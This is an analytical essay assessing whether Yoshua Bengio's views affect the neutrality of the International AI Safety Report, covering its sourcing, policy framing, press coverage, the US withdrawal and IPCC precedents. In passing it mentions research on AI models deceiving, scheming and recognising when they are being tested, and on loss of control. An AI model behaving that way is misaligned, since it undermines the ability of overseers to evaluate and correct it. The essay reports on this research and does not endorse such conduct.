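The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is much broader than the February definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident does not meet the February definition but arguably meets the panel's. If the 2027 edition adopted the broader wording, it could report that loss of control had already happened, and a reader who missed the change might think that the much worse event described in 2026 had occurred.

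## What counts as evidence, and whether the report argues for caution

Writers can make a risk look larger without using alarming words, by accepting weaker evidence for it than for other risks. They can also frame the evidence so that only one policy seems sensible. In the 2026 edition, the sources on loss of control are less often peer-reviewed than those on deepfakes and scams, though there are ordinary reasons for that. The clearest argument for caution in any edition is one sentence in the interim report. The decision to assess AI's risks but not its benefits creates a more lasting slant.

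### The rules for sources

The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers justified this by how fast the field moves, and promised to cite "only high-quality sources". They listed six signs of quality: a source makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, admits their limitations, and has been influential among scientists.

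These criteria are sensible but leave much to judgement, and the last one is hard to apply to new work. Bengio and colleagues do not repeat them in the introduction to the 2026 edition, where they state only that they drew on "a broad range" of evidence published before December 2025. One of their main sources on loss of control is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review) from November 2025, which had at most a few weeks to become influential. They took from it the three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. The preprint's first author, Charlotte Stix, was also one of the edition's writers, but in the text the idea is credited only to "researchers". A reader would not guess how new the source was or that one of the edition's writers had worked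 on it, although scientists often cite their own work and the three features are hardly controversial.

The report flags company research with an asterisk. In the interim report, the asterisk meant that an AI company had published the work or employed at least half of a preprint's authors. The 2026 rule requires more than half, so a paper with exactly half its authors at a company no longer gets one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which staff at OpenAI and Apollo Research co-wrote about OpenAI's own models, has no asterisk.

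### A sample of the references

The table compares the 2026 edition's section on loss of control with its section on AI-generated content and crime, chosen as an example of present harms. It includes every work first cited in either section (references 690 to 753 and 282 to 335, respectively).

| Type of source | Loss of control | AI-generated content and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Journals, book chapters and main conferences | 27 (42%) | 31 (57%) |
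| Preprints not marked as company work | 22 (34%) | 7 (13%) |
| Company work | 7 (11%) | 5 (9%) |
| Other reports, web pages and workshop papers | 8 (13%) | 11 (20%) |
| **Total** | **64** | **54** |

The first row is a proxy for peer review and errs on the high side. For crime, it includes three articles from American law reviews, which students usually edit. For loss of control, it includes three classic works by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, cited to show that the worry is old. Without those three classic works, the share for loss of control falls to 39%.

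The table also understates how much the section on loss of control depends on companies, because it leaves out works that the edition cited in earlier sections. With those included, 14 of 81 works on loss of control have an asterisk, compared with 4 of 54 on crime.

The report cites peer-reviewed research for some important claims but not for others. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are "starting to reliably demonstrate" situational awareness, which includes recognising when they are being tested. They support this with three preprints and two system cards, in which companies describe their own models. They cite a peer-reviewed journal article for the finding that listeners mistook cloned voices for real ones.

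Still, the sample is poor evidence that Bengio accepted weaker evidence for the risk he worries about most. Many experiments on deception in AI date from 2024 or 2025, too recently for much of the work to have gone through a journal, while researchers have studied deepfakes for longer. Some of the deception experiments also require access that only the developers have. The section on jobs, which has little to do with extinction, relies on unreviewed work too. It cites ten working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research alone, which economists circulate before peer review. If the writers had required peer review, they would have had to leave out much of the newest evidence on several risks.

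The present-harm section also contains a worse lapse than any of these. Its summary box states that "studies show" that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but the main text cites only one study, a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company. The figure was more than six years old when the edition came out, and the tools for making such videos had changed completely.

Deeptrace's report has no asterisk, and neither do two works from Anthropic in the section on loss of control or an OpenAI paper in the section on jobs. A survey on deepfakes by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British public research body, seems to have one by mistake. The errors are spread over three sections, so they look like carelessness rather than an attempt to hide where the evidence on one risk came from.

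### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues link the evidence to policy through what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

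For example, in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A government that made such safeguards compulsory might burden harmless models for years. But if it waited for proof that a model could help in practice, that proof might come from an attack.

Bengio and colleagues repeatedly describe the drawbacks of both too much caution and too little. In the section on future capabilities, they warn against both underestimating new abilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical use. In the section on loss of control, they note that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk.

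The dilemma is worded against both options. Acting "too early" is a mistake by definition, and "waiting for conclusive evidence" is easy to reject because regulators rarely apply that standard to anything. Most of the dispute is about how much evidence a measure should require, given the burden it imposes, which the dilemma barely addresses.

The executive summary also describes the risk of acting too soon more mildly than the risk of delay. The first is "ineffective interventions", and the second is "potentially serious negative impacts" on society. Bad regulation can hurt people too, for instance by delaying a useful medical tool or protecting large companies from smaller rivals. Readers who compare the two phrases will probably lean towards acting early.

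The dilemma also depends on AI improving faster than the evidence does. Someone who expects progress to stall can wait for better evidence. Elsewhere in the edition, Bengio and colleagues treat a stall as plausible, but they present the dilemma as a problem policymakers already have.

In the wider debate over AI regulation, people who want governments to meet a high standard of evidence before they regulate often call for "evidence-based AI policy". Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used similar calls for evidence to delay regulation. They thought the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

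In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were more favourable to the phrase. But they too wanted policy to generate evidence as well as follow it, for example through greater transparency from AI companies and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

Both papers therefore point to an option that the evidence dilemma tends to obscure, which is for a government to require companies to disclose what they know and decide on stricter rules later. The idea has support well beyond the people most worried about extinction. Casper and Bommasani have written for all three main editions, and Bommasani's co-authors included Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, two of the report's senior advisers from the sceptical and present-harm side. But some of the original problem remains, because a duty to disclose is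 itself a regulation and somebody has to decide which suspected risks justify the burden.

On the whole, the evidence dilemma is a fair description that leans slightly towards early action. It does not place the burden of proof on anyone. Bengio's later call at the UN Security Council for proof of safety before training went much further and would place that burden on the companies.

### The precaution sentence

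The interim report went further by invoking the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not put off protecting people from serious harm just because the science is uncertain. Bengio and his co-writers argued in the conclusion that because AI's effects would probably be profound and progress might continue to be rapid, the principle "implies an urgent need" to broker consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks.

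This is a policy recommendation, though a vague one. It is also hard to reconcile with the introduction, which left policymakers to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution". Governments disagree about whether to accept the precautionary principle at all. Its critics object that delaying a useful technology can also do serious harm. A neutral survey could have described that disagreement, but the interim report's conclusion takes the principle for granted.

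The request in the sentence is mild, since many people who think extinction by AI is absurd would still support more research and more international discussion. The conclusion contains nothing like the pause that Bengio had called for fourteen months earlier. If he used it to promote his campaign, he asked for much less than he had before. The reasoning behind the request is closer to his own views, since he has argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. There is no public record of who wrote the sentence, but he had the final say on it.

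The principle did not become a theme of the series. It does not appear in the interim report's own executive summary, or in the executive summary or introduction of the 2026 edition. In that introduction, Bengio and colleagues say only that they want people to make decisions with the best possible understanding of capabilities, risks and ways to manage them. They open the chapter on risks by warning that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe, or that it "requires policy action".

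The report still contains small pieces of advice. The 2026 edition calls contingency planning for several scenarios "essential" and states that regulators "will therefore need to consider" rules that can adapt to rapid change. In the section on AI-generated content, it identifies a need for several ways to report incidents. All three come from outside the section on loss of control, so they look more like policy writers' habits than part of the chair's campaign.

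### Bengio's note on o3

Bengio speaks most openly in his own voice in the January 2025 edition's signed note about OpenAI's o3 model. He reported that o3 had outperformed many human experts on some difficult programming and scientific reasoning tests, and had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had recently thought out of reach.

The main lessons he drew from this were that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that developers might overcome some earlier limitations by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes models more expensive to run, but he pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that researchers could reduce these costs.

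The evidence was thin by the interim report's criteria. OpenAI had not released o3, and the scores were early results the company had chosen to share. Bengio acknowledged this and wrote that no information yet confirmed or ruled out "major novel and/or immediate risks". He added that the same abilities could help people defend themselves against misuse and malfunctions.

The note had more influence than its length would suggest because it begins on page 11, two pages before the key findings. Anyone who goes through the report in order reads the chair's opinion before the conclusions of the 96 experts. He also told readers to interpret the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. Most people will take this to mean that the risks are somewhat greater than stated. He called research on the safety implications "an urgent priority" for the coming weeks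 and months. This echoes the interim report's conclusion, though he addressed it to researchers rather than governments.

A signed note is a reasonable way to handle late news, because readers know whose opinion they are getting. Bengio could have made the same points less prominently at the back of the report.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A chair could also use forecasts to alarm readers, since nobody can check a forecast when it is made. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio presented the new forecasts and scenarios as a way to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The OECD developed four scenarios for 2030, all of which Bengio and colleagues describe as plausible.

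| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still has trouble learning new skills | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
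| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

The set is balanced, with two scenarios slower than the recent trend and only one faster. None describes a catastrophe. But the OECD gave no probabilities, so a reader could easily assume that all four are equally likely.

Some of the forecasts include probabilities. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. "Superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%, rising to 18% if AI systems came to outperform people on month-long research projects. A chair trying to make rapid progress look inevitable would have had little reason to include the 8% figure. The edition gives no probability for extinction or loss of control. Those forecasts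 would have been the most useful to Bengio's campaign and the most open to attack.

As with loss of control, the February text made AI look less capable than it soon proved to be. Its forecasts have already proved too low in at least one respect. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. In 2025, the best systems had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two and a half hours. At that doubling rate, they would have reached 27 hours in about two years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had already reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

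### Risks without benefits

None of the editions sets out to assess the benefits of AI. The January 2025 edition acknowledges that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", but says it will focus on the risks and how to reduce them. The 2026 edition mentions uses in healthcare, science and education in one paragraph of its executive summary.

This choice came mainly from the governments, since the Bletchley mandate covered only capabilities and risks. The first two editions went beyond that mandate in other ways, so Bengio might have been able to add a chapter on benefits. But properly assessing what AI could do for medicine, education and economic growth would have needed many more specialists, and perhaps a second report.

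The report still includes some evidence about benefits. In the section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues cite a review which found that AI usually raised productivity on particular tasks by 20% to 60% in controlled studies, and by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. They also cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower.

All three main editions also use AI's benefits as an argument for safety. Each states, in similar words, that people can enjoy AI's full benefits only if they manage its risks. This is true of a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but less obviously true of a safety rule that delays a good medical tool by two years, where more safety means fewer benefits, at least for a time. The passage on keeping AI out of critical settings acknowledges such trade-offs, but the executive summaries, which far more people will read, mostly present safety and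 benefits as supporting each other.

The omission also weakens the report's presentation of the evidence dilemma. The 2026 edition's chapter on risks helps a minister judge the harm from waiting, but no comparable chapter covers the harm from acting too early, so she would have to estimate that from other sources. AI companies and economic ministries publish plenty of growth forecasts, but many of the forecasters have an interest in making the benefits look large.

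## How governments, the press and the public judge the report's fairness

Nobody prominent appears to have publicly argued that Bengio should not chair the International AI Safety Report. Critics have objected to his influence on a different report, to the contents of this one, and to the fear of AI catastrophe in general. The United States is the only country to have dropped out, and its AI policy explains that decision fairly well without reference to Bengio's role.

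### Objections to Bengio, to the report and to AI safety

Only one critic seems to have named Bengio as a distorting influence on an official assessment, and that was the UN panel's. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" because it leaves out the people who build them and set their goals. He wrote that "Bengio's x-risk orientation is present in this definition", referring to Bengio's concern with existential risk. He also thought that warnings about AI's terrifying power were free advertising for AI companies.

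Salvaggio's own history of such definitions weakens his case against Bengio. The OECD deleted the words "human-defined objectives" from its definition in November 2023, more than two years before the UN panel had any members. The objection also applies less well to the International AI Safety Report, because in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from data and explain in the next sentence how developers create it.

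Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, made nearly the same complaint without naming anyone. They asked why the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, and noted that these priorities "mirror the research agendas" of some of its most prominent members. The panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, they argued, so readers could not tell whether a topic was prominent because it was important or because of who sat on the panel. They did not doubt those members' integrity. The same question applies to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, because the consultation behind its narrower scope was not explained. The links to donors that Ahmed reported also concern the UN panel.

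At least two people have criticised the International AI Safety Report itself under their own names. Ciarán Seoighe objected to the interim report's tone and omissions. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responded to the January 2025 edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He called the report's main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative", but complained that it dealt mostly with technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe works in system safety, the study of how accidents arise from the combination of machines, people and organisations. Neither critic asked for a different chair, and Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

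Objections to the whole idea of AI catastrophe are much more common, and Yann LeCun's is the best known. When *The Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, in 2024 whether people should be afraid of AI, he called the idea "complete B.S." PC Gamer reported the remark under a headline saying this was the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". He and Bengio still disagreed in February 2026, when *Safety vs Innovation* (Daou, 2026) described a discussion with both of them. But LeCun does not appear to have attacked the report or Bengio's position as its chair, and Meta reviewed the drafts of both full editions. Richard Sutton, who refused to sign the pause letter in 2023, likewise criticised the campaign rather than the report.

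Opponents could have objected to Bengio personally, as people reportedly did to Paul Christiano in a similar case. In spring 2024, Christiano, then an adviser to the interim report, was about to join the US AI Safety Institute. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* repeated a claim by two anonymous sources that staff at the institute's parent agency were "revolting" over his views. They allegedly feared for the institute's "objectivity and integrity". The story is thinly sourced, but no similar story about Bengio seems to have appeared.

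The lack of complaints is only modest evidence that people consider Bengio fair, because someone who thinks the report is propaganda may not read it. Bengio also chose most of the people who work on it, whereas Christiano was joining an agency whose staff had no say in his views and had their own reputation to protect.

### How journalists covered the launches

Some coverage of the interim report in May 2024 was quite restrained. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and stressed that nobody knew where AI was going. He listed scams, disinformation, discrimination, job losses and unpredictable misbehaviour among the risks, but did not mention extinction.

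The clearest confusion of Bengio's opinions with the report's findings came in February 2025, when he presented the first full edition in Paris. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) was a story from the news agency AFP that The Sun Malaysia ran under the same headline. In the text, however, Bengio himself "fears" loss of control in the longer term. A reader who saw only the headline would have mistaken his fear for a warning from 96 experts. The report did discuss the danger, but its writers described experts as divided and saw no meaningful risk from current systems.

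Two British outlets avoided this mistake in their headlines. *The Guardian* presented its article as a summary of what the report said on "jobs, climate, cyberwar and more". Sky News more dramatically emphasized an arms race and "superhuman" systems, but attributed the warning to the "'Godfather' of AI".

The Canadian technology site BetaKit headlined its article on the second full edition *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. The article followed the executive summary closely, including the possibility that progress might slow or plateau, but left out loss of control. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology publisher heise online, was also mostly sober, though its headline called existing safety practices "insufficient". The table compares some of the press wording with the nearest passage in the report.

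| Outlet and edition | In the press | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Free Malaysia Today, 2025 | The report "pushed for tighter regulations" | The report "does not recommend specific policies" |
| BetaKit, 2026 | "Rapid capability gains" | Capabilities are improving "rapidly but unevenly" |
| heise online, 2026 | The risk of loss of control "still exists" | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
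| heise online, 2026 | The report "calls for" work on critical infrastructure | Stronger infrastructure is one example of a way to build resilience |

The press version is a little stronger in every row. Journalists often cut qualifications to save space, and would probably have done so with a report by any chair. Heise's English text is also a translation, which may have affected its wording. Two of the four changes turn a survey into a set of demands. These matter more for perceived neutrality because the ban on recommendations is one of the main grounds for calling the report neutral. China Daily did report that the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

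These articles are too small a part of the coverage to show how often such slips happen. They suggest that a journalist who relied on the executive summary would write a milder story than one who relied on an interview with Bengio. None of the articles said that the report predicts extinction.

Bengio's warnings also circulated separately from the report. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards recorded his October 2025 extinction warning as *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary described him as a leading researcher and a "godfather of AI". The OECD nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, but it states in a notice that such entries do not represent its official views.

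### Speaking as chair and speaking as a researcher

Bengio sometimes tells interviewers which role he is speaking in. In his interview with Transformer for the launch of the 2026 edition, he spoke as a researcher on two subjects. He thought international agreements were in countries' "rational interest", as with the management of nuclear risks. He replied "I really don't know" when asked whether anyone could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, before AI transforms society.

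It was sensible to label these two answers, since one recommended a policy and the other was a personal forecast. But he didn't label his remark that the ball was in policymakers' hands, which Transformer used as its headline. He also didn't label his comment that "we can't be in total denial" about risks for which evidence was appearing. The comment fairly summarizes some of the experiments in the report, but it implies that some people are in denial, and he and his co-writers would not have worded it that way in the report.

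In the same interview, Bengio complained that people paid too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power. Yet the edition he was launching no longer had a section on market concentration. The interview is therefore better evidence than his later UN speech that he did not choose the report's topics to match his own concerns.

Bengio's roles as chair and advocate are harder to separate when he is making his own case. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a mid-2024 defence of his views on catastrophic risk, he mentioned that he was chairing the report. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that love for his children had led him to change his mind about AI, then summarised the report before turning to his own proposals. He was open about what he was doing, and could hardly have hidden his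 most important public job. But people who hear the report's findings at the start of an argument for Scientist AI will probably remember them as support for it.

Other people often link Bengio's role as chair to his concern about catastrophe. Daou, for example, mentioned both in the same sentence when introducing him. At the UN, Bengio went further and voiced the concern in an official role. Xinhua quoted a July 2026 press release from the UN panel in which he said, as co-chair, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but science cannot guarantee it about many other things either, and Bengio chose to make the point about AI.

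A short public rule would help, such as a promise that Bengio speaks as chair only in statements issued by the Office of the Chair. Journalists could still ignore it, but they would know which of his remarks the report's contributors had some reason to endorse.

### The American withdrawal

When the second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support it. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but had not signed the final one. He did not say why, but commented that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce, whose official Saif Khan had been the American nominee for the previous edition, did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the officials objected to something in the text.

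The First Key Update, published by the UK government in October 2025, still counted 30 countries on the panel, as many as in January 2025, so the United States probably left late in the process. American researchers stayed involved, and at least ten of the 2026 report's writers worked at American universities or think tanks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft.

The obvious explanation is the change of government. The writers had finished the previous edition under President Biden, and it appeared nine days after President Trump took office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. In February 2025, the United States had also refused to join the Paris summit statement, which Bengio did not write.

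In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that international forums, such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" protected established companies and held back developing countries. He did not mention Bengio or the report, although Bengio presented it at the same summit.

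American officials continued to take this position. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), Jacob Helberg of the State Department described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordination on deepfakes, cybersecurity and threats to physical infrastructure. The International AI Safety Report covers deepfakes and cybersecurity in detail, so even by American officials' standards it is not entirely about speculative dangers.

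Opposition to global governance does not fully explain the decision, because the report has no governing power and recommends no policies. The administration was also evidently willing to sign some international texts on AI. In February 2026, the month the report came out, the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement supported by China, the EU and every G7 country, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, whereas the report is about AI's risks, so the administration may have objected to the report's subject.

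That would still not make Bengio the cause of the American refusal. The governments at Bletchley chose risk as the report's subject, and this administration would probably have responded the same way to an equally strict mandate under another chair. His reputation may have made refusal a little easier for an official who already disliked the report, but no American official seems to have said so. The comments the United States sent on the drafts could settle much of this. If it objected to particular passages on loss of control, for instance, the report's content would look like a more important reason for the refusal than it does now.

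The other 29 countries could also have left, but none did. China, India and the EU kept their nominees. Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote his foreword on India's behalf, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote another. Staying is a weak endorsement, since the nominees only gave technical feedback and a seat on the panel requires little of a government. India also had a reason to stay because it was hosting the summit, and China had an obvious interest in remaining after its main rival had left. But governments with such different interests would not all have the same reason to tolerate a slanted report.

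In February 2026, the UN General Assembly also appointed Bengio, from more than 2,600 applicants, to the scientific panel he now co-chairs. His views had been public for almost three years by then. The Assembly approved a list of 40 names, so its decision does not show what each government thought of him, but it suggests that most did not consider his campaigning a disqualification.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

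There appears to be no poll on whether the public trusts the report or its chair. The closest evidence comes from experiments about scientists who take public positions, mostly on climate change and American politics.

John Kotcher and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments on advocacy by scientists in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 American adults a statement by a fictional climate scientist, chosen at random from six. The mildest reported a scientific finding, others described risks or called for action in general, and two promoted a specific policy. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in every case except when he called for more nuclear power plants, which lowered his credibility. Calling for limits on carbon emissions from power plants did not, so promoting a specific policy was not enough to lower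 it. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements.

The result is reassuring for campaigners but not conclusive. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and comparing two such groups could easily miss a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. A loss of that size might matter if it built up over years of interviews.

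*Values in Environmental Research* (2017), by Kevin Elliott and colleagues, reports online experiments on how disclosing personal values affects a scientist's credibility. In one, a fictional scientist assessed the evidence on the health effects of BPA, a chemical used in plastics, which is somewhat like a chair's work. In another, the scientist recommended a policy on BPA. Disclosure tended to reduce the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether participants shared the scientist's values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy. The team called this evidence preliminary. It suggests that Bengio could reassure some readers and put off others by disclosing his own values.

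The losses can be much larger when scientists take sides between political parties. Floyd Zhang tested the effects of the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in an experiment with 4,260 people, reported in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly changed.

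Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg found a broader penalty in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). They showed about 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists invented academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Participants rated the neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction. The size of the penalty depended on the rater's politics.

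*Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, found that a majority wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. Respondents were saying what they want in general, and they may react differently to a scientist who supports a policy they dislike.

Bengio's position is closer to that of the scientist in Kotcher's experiment than to *Nature*'s, because he warns about a risk in his own field and does not campaign for a party. The single-sentence extinction statement resembles the experiment's general call for action. His later demands for licences and compulsory insurance resemble its two specific policies, only one of which hurt the scientist's credibility. But Kratsios's speech shows that AI safety can become a partisan subject. If American voters come to associate warnings about AI with one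 party, the results for *Nature* will be a better guide, and Bengio could lose readers on one side without changing anything he says.

Other differences make it risky to apply any of these results to the report. Participants judged a stranger or a journal within minutes of reading a short text, while Bengio has been giving warnings for more than three years. Most participants were ordinary Americans, but the report is written for officials in many countries, who have advisers and can read the evidence themselves. None of the experiments tested whether a chair's opinions affect trust in a document by a hundred experts. The other experts' involvement might preserve trust in the report, or readers might treat it all as Bengio's, especially after seeing the "Bengio-led" headline.

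Researchers could test directly and fairly cheaply whether Bengio's interviews affect how fair officials think the report is. They could give officials the 2026 executive summary, tell some of them nothing about the chair, and show others one of his interviews first. If both groups rated the summary equally fair, the worry about perceived neutrality would be much weaker.

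## How other scientific assessments handle a chair with public views

Bengio named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, as an inspiration for his report. Two of its chairs also had strong public opinions about their subject. Governments voted the first out of office, and the second was chair when an error and a series of complaints led to an outside review of the IPCC. Neither had the power Bengio had under the 2024 rules to decide a report's wording alone.

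### How the IPCC limits its chair

The IPCC's 195 member governments elect its chair, with one vote each, whereas the UK government picked Bengio. An IPCC member government that finds a candidate too alarmist or too complacent can vote for someone else. In July 2023, the members chose Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, over the Brazilian scientist Thelma Krug by 90 votes to 69.

An IPCC chair has little control over the text. Hundreds of scientists in three working groups draft the main reports, and governments elect two co-chairs for each group, usually one from a rich country and one from a developing country. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with comments on the drafts. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can find out who objected to a passage and how the authors answered, which readers of Bengio's report cannot do.

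Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, moving on only when none of them objects. The authors attend and can reject any change that contradicts their chapters. A chair who wanted to add the word "catastrophic" would have to persuade both the authors and governments with views as different as Saudi Arabia's and Tuvalu's.

Pouget and colleagues put the whole IPCC process at five to seven years, so an AI report that started at Bletchley Park in November 2023 would have come out in late 2028 at the earliest. They also mentioned the accusation that the IPCC's predictions were too optimistic because governments had to compromise. In April 2014, governments approving an IPCC Summary for Policymakers removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead a chapter,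 complained that the document should be called a summary "by" policymakers.

Line-by-line approval by governments reduces the chair's influence by increasing theirs. This would have been a particular problem for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, because the United States could have blocked the summary under the IPCC's rules. As it was, the United States could only decline to support the edition.

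The UN's committee on atomic radiation is closer to Bengio's arrangement. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable, which AI science is not.

### Watson and Pachauri

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who worked at the World Bank, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the human causes of climate change. In February 2001, the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. In April 2002, the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson 76 votes to 49. The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil caused the American decision, and many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from the developing world.

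Replacing Watson did not make the IPCC's reports milder. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2007, under Pachauri, it called this "very likely". New evidence explains the change well, and neither chair wrote the finding. The episode suggests that replacing a chair has little effect on the content when the procedure already limits the chair's power. It also shows a drawback of elections, since a chair who wants a second term has a reason not to upset powerful governments. An elected chair of an AI report would face similar pressure, and AI companies would have a reason to lobby.

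Pachauri was outspoken too. He urged people to eat less meat. In 2009 he said that he could not take a position as chair on a proposed limit for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but that he supported it "as a human being". Bengio drew a similar distinction when he told Transformer which answers he was giving as a researcher. This distinction protects a chair from accusations of misusing his office, but a reader who sees "UN climate chief" in a headline will probably miss it.

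Critics also attacked Pachauri over money. He ran an energy research institute in New Delhi and advised banks and companies, and in December 2009 *The Sunday Telegraph* suggested that he was profiting from his position. The accountants KPMG found that the companies' payments had gone to his institute, and the newspaper apologised in August 2010. That finding cleared him of enriching himself, but an institute's income can matter to its director even if he receives none of it, and this applies equally to Bengio and LawZero.

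The most damaging episode began with a baseless claim in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When an Indian government paper cast doubt on the glaciers' rapid retreat, Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, called it "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. Pachauri had not written the passage, but his public certainty made it harder for outsiders to believe that the IPCC would treat objections fairly, which is a risk for any chair who also campaigns.

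### What the 2010 review recommended

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate Change Assessments*, came out in August 2010. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, and the report recommended a strict one covering everyone from the chair to the technical staff who helped prepare assessments. It also recommended limiting each chair to one assessment.

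The committee noted criticism of IPCC leaders for seeming to advocate particular climate policies, and warned that straying into advocacy could "only hurt IPCC's credibility". It asked for guidelines on who could speak for the organisation and how. By this standard, Bengio's general warnings are less of a problem than his calls for licences and compulsory insurance. The later experiment by Kotcher and colleagues suggests the committee was too sure that advocacy would damage credibility.

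The committee also noted that the US National Research Council's rules call for balancing strong points of view and avoiding conflicts of interest. Bengio's belief that AI could cause extinction is a strong point of view. Others can balance it on a writing team of 33 people, but nobody can do so when he is the sole chair, however many sceptics advise him.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Its leaders and authors submit declarations to a standing committee, which checks them for conflicts. The declarations are confidential, as Tucker and colleagues noted, so readers have to trust the committee's conclusions.

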